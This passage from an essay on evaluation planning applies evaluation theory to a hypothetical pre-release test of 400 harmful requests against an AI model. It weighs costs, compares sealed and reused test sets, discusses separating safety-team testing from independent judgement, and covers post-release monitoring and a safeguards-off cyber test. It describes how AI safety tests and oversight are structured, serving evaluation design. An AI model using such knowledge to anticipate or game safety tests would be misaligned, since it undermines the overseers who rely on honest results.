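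Patton treats that decision as the best evidence that the evaluation had the right focus. The decision does show that the findings suited the decision makers, but a cheaper version of the programme might have been better for the children, and the evaluation wasn't designed to test that.

For the 400 requests, the planner can rank the purposes by what each result could change. If the law requires the test, compliance has to come first, although it may need little beyond good records. The release decision comes next if the committee would delay the launch over a bad result. Six months earlier, improvement would have ranked above the release decision, because there was no finished model to judge. Patton thinks a long evaluation can cover many purposes, but each stage needs a clear priority.

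### When a weaker method is good enough

Wei describes RAND's methods as a ladder on which greater realism requires more money, time and expertise. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and finally studies of how much a model helps people. The 400-request test is close to the second rung, since it records what the model writes but not what a criminal could do with it.

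Mark, Henry and Julnes gave four factors for deciding whether to accept a weaker design: its cost relative to a stronger one, the cost of a wrong answer, whether people would notice and reverse an error, and how much evidence already exists. An invented calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a serious fault. The weaker test would miss the fault 20 per cent of the time and the stronger one 5 per cent, but the stronger test costs $3 million more. If *H* is the harm from a missed fault, the stronger test prevents an average harm of

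0.10 × (0.20 − 0.05) × *H* = 0.015 × *H*

It is worth the extra money if *H* is more than $200 million. This assumes that the developer repairs any fault it finds and that neither test gives false alarms. *H* also has to include harm to strangers, which a developer may be tempted to leave out.

Weaker designs cost much less than stronger ones. The biology trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time, whereas a developer can send 400 requests to a model in an afternoon. For a frontier model, however, the cost of a stronger design should be compared with the cost of a delay or an accident, and a few million dollars may be small beside either.

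The harm from a wrong evaluation result varies greatly with the risk being tested. If a model writes clumsy phishing emails, an extra test may cost more than the damage the emails would do. If a model could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands, almost any test that would noticeably reduce the chance of missing this is worth running.

Whether a developer can reverse a release depends largely on who controls the model. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, add a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. If monitoring prevented 90% of the harm, the stronger test would be worthwhile only if *H* in the calculation exceeded $2 billion. But monitoring doesn't help with a fault that nobody notices, and the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

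Prior evidence is strongest for a small update to a model that testers have already examined thoroughly. If that evidence lowered the estimated chance of a serious fault from 10 to 2 per cent, the break-even figure would rise from $200 million to $1 billion. Results from a predecessor are a poor guide to a much more capable model. Prior evidence can also count against a method. The biology trial, for example, counts against using benchmark scores to judge what novices could do.

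A simple test of phishing requests could be enough for a small update to a hosted model, but a new open-weight model that might help with biological weapons needs a much stronger test.

### Planning tools made for AI

Organisations that use AI to help poor countries have already adapted some of these tools. In April 2025, Abrol, Chia and colleagues from the Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development and other groups proposed four levels of evaluation in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. Evaluators test the model, then the product, then its effect on users, and finally its impact on outcomes such as health or income.

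Suppose a charity builds a helpline chatbot for pregnant women. At the model level, evaluators compare its answers with ones that experts have written. For example, the chatbot should refer a woman who reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision to a nurse at once. At the product level, they check whether women use the helpline and return to it. They then study what the women learn, feel and do as a result, and only after that run a randomised trial to test whether the helpline improves their health.

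Abrol and colleagues want funders to match the evaluation to the product's stage and not demand an impact study too early. They also describe an impact study that affected a decision. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo ran a randomised evaluation of Letrus, an AI platform that gives pupils feedback on their essays. Pupils who used it scored higher on national writing tests than those who didn't, and the state extended it to all its schools.

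The Center for Global Development brought together 30 experts in December 2025 to discuss the framework. The Center's *The London Convening* reports that the experts thought it useful to define a minimum evaluation for each level, since many organisations cannot afford the most advanced methods. They also wanted evaluators to look for harm to women and vulnerable groups at every level, and to use a theory of change to connect the levels.

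IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* objects that the four levels focus on the user and can overlook everyone else. For example, a midwife might use an AI tool correctly and refer more women with high-risk pregnancies to a hospital that has no room for them. Testing the tool and the midwife would not reveal this problem. IDinsight therefore wants to study how the whole service works, and to start an impact trial only if the service is being delivered satisfactorily.

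The four levels suit the hospital manager choosing a helpdesk chatbot better than they suit the release committee. She can begin with a small pilot and stop it if staff don't use the product, but the committee can't wait for a model to harm people before deciding whether it is dangerous. The framework also doesn't cover a regulator checking whether the developer followed a rule.

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a way to turn the concerns of people who will use a system or live with its effects into things an evaluator can measure. Their example is a railway company that wants AI software to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, which becomes a question about productivity. They also worry that hurried staff will simply accept the top-ranked candidates, which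 becomes a question about over-reliance.

The team records these questions in a "Context Brief", along with the workflow, the decisions ahead and the evidence still missing, such as how often staff override the ranking. The brief limits the choice of method. A test on a computer can show how the software ranks applicants, but evaluators have to watch the staff to measure over-reliance. Holmes and colleagues warn that the process depends on skilled interviewers and good company records, which many organisations lack.

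### Whether the tools improve decisions

There is little evidence that any of these tools leads to better decisions. In the 1970s Patton and his students asked people about 20 evaluations of federal health programmes. Of those who answered, 78 per cent of decision makers and 90 per cent of evaluators said that the evaluation had affected the programme. None of the evaluations led directly to a major decision, though in one case a negative finding accounted for about a third of the decision to end a pilot programme. Nobody interviewed had thought carefully about how to use the findings before receiving them, so the evaluations had some influence without the planning that Patton recommends. The study can't show how much planning would have added.

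A 1991 study of 332 Canadian evaluations, which Patton cites, comes closer to testing his advice. Evaluators who had identified specific decision makers reported significantly more direct use of their findings. But decision makers are easier to identify where somebody already wants the results, and the evaluators were reporting on their own success. Use is also a weak measure of quality, because an official can act on a finding and still make a bad decision.

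The tools for AI have even less evidence to support them. The four levels came from watching nonprofits build AI products, Holmes and colleagues tried their tool only on a hypothetical company, and Wei offers professional advice without comparing it with anything else. The best argument for using such tools is that they take little time and effort. A rehearsal takes an hour and could prevent a useless test, but a long assessment involving nine people is harder to justify without better evidence.

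### Combining purposes or separating them

Mark, Henry and Julnes hold that one evaluation can serve several purposes if the evaluators have enough skill and resources, but that most evaluations serve only one or two. Patton is more pessimistic about combining improvement and judgement, because "the same data seldom serve both purposes well".

The easiest way to combine purposes is to share the data and analyse it separately for each purpose. This works for the regulator and the release committee, who both need results from the final version under rules fixed in advance. The regulator reads the transcripts to check the procedure, and the committee reads them to judge the danger. Sharing works badly if one use spoils the data for another, as when the safety team trains the model on the requests.

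A staged evaluation avoids this by finishing the work for one purpose before starting on the next. Patton's best example is a computer-based literacy project for adults in Saint Paul, Minnesota. An evaluator on the project's staff spent 16 months helping to improve it. Two independent social scientists from the University of Minnesota then judged the result and reported six months before the trial ended, so officials had time to use their findings. The city's schools made the project permanent. The evaluation cost $70,300, about 5 per cent of the project's $1.3 million budget.

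Findings from one stage can also be used for the purpose of another. Patton tells of another Saint Paul project, the Saturn School, which was supposed to have three years of evaluation for improvement before anyone judged it. An internal report on its problems reached the newspapers, and district officials responded by changing personnel and forcing changes to the programme. People who had spoken openly about its faults felt betrayed. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by using a safety team's early failures against the team at a release meeting.

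Separate bodies protect the judgement best, as long as the outside body doesn't depend on the developer for its income or access. They also take the most work, since two groups have to learn how the same system works. Outsiders who know nothing about earlier failures may also test for the wrong things. The safety team can reduce that problem by telling the outside evaluator which kinds of request have caused trouble, while the evaluator keeps its test items secret. The team will be more open if the developer doesn't penalise it for faults it has already fixed.

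Evaluators therefore gain the most from separating tests used for improvement from tests used for judgement. They can usually use the same test to judge compliance and merit, and a researcher can reuse much of the material later if the settings match those she needs.

### A plan for the 400 requests

Suppose the developer starts planning twelve weeks before the launch and has the resources for two sets of 400 requests. The planner spends the first two weeks on the rehearsal, the evaluability check and the rules. All four users can share a definition of refusal, a grading rubric, the logging software and a specification for the mix of blunt requests, stories and other languages. In the same two weeks, the committee chooses its pass mark, and the company's lawyers identify the legal duty the test is meant to meet.

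The safety team gets one set of requests, which it can use as often as it likes for six weeks. The team can switch off one safeguard at a time, read every transcript and retrain the model. Nobody outside the team treats the resulting scores as evidence that the model is safe.

An outside evaluator keeps the other set sealed. Four weeks before the launch, the developer freezes the model, and the evaluator sends each sealed request once to the complete product, with its normal safeguards on. It also sends 200 harmless requests to check for needless refusals. Security experts then check whether the harmful answers would work. The committee meets two weeks before the launch, early enough to postpone it.

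If the model fails, the developer needs a new sealed set before trying again. A second attempt nearly doubles the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck, so the committee should also decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

| User | What the sealed test provides | What the user needs separately |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Transcripts, settings, dates and proof that the rules came first | Evidence on any legal duty that refusals do not cover |
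| Release committee | The refusal rate of the final product and a judgement of how harmful its failures are | A test of the model's cyber skills with safeguards off, and evidence of its benefits |
| Safety team | The failed transcripts, after the release decision | Its own set of requests, available throughout development |
| Researcher | One model's result and, later, the used requests | Models from other developers, and matched plain and fictional requests |

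The test with safeguards off needs its own closely monitored, isolated environment. The researcher's work can wait until after the launch, when she can use 100 of the old requests to compare plain and fictional versions across ten developers' models. She would need an agreement on how to handle any dangerous answers.

If the developer has the resources for only one set of requests and one run, the planner has to return to her ranking. Because the launch is close and the committee would act on a bad score, she should keep the requests sealed and use them on the final version. The committee and the regulator would still get most of what they need from that run. The safety team would lose its repeated tests and have to rely on a few dozen requests that its engineers write themselves, at least until it receives the failed transcripts. The researcher would lose the most, since she would have only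 one model's result. The committee would also have to judge the model's cyber skills and its benefits from other evidence.

If the rehearsal shows that the committee would launch the model whatever its score, the developer should instead give the requests to the safety team, which can use them to make the model safer. The developer should also keep the records that the law requires. The committee would have to admit that it was releasing the model without an independent test of its refusals.
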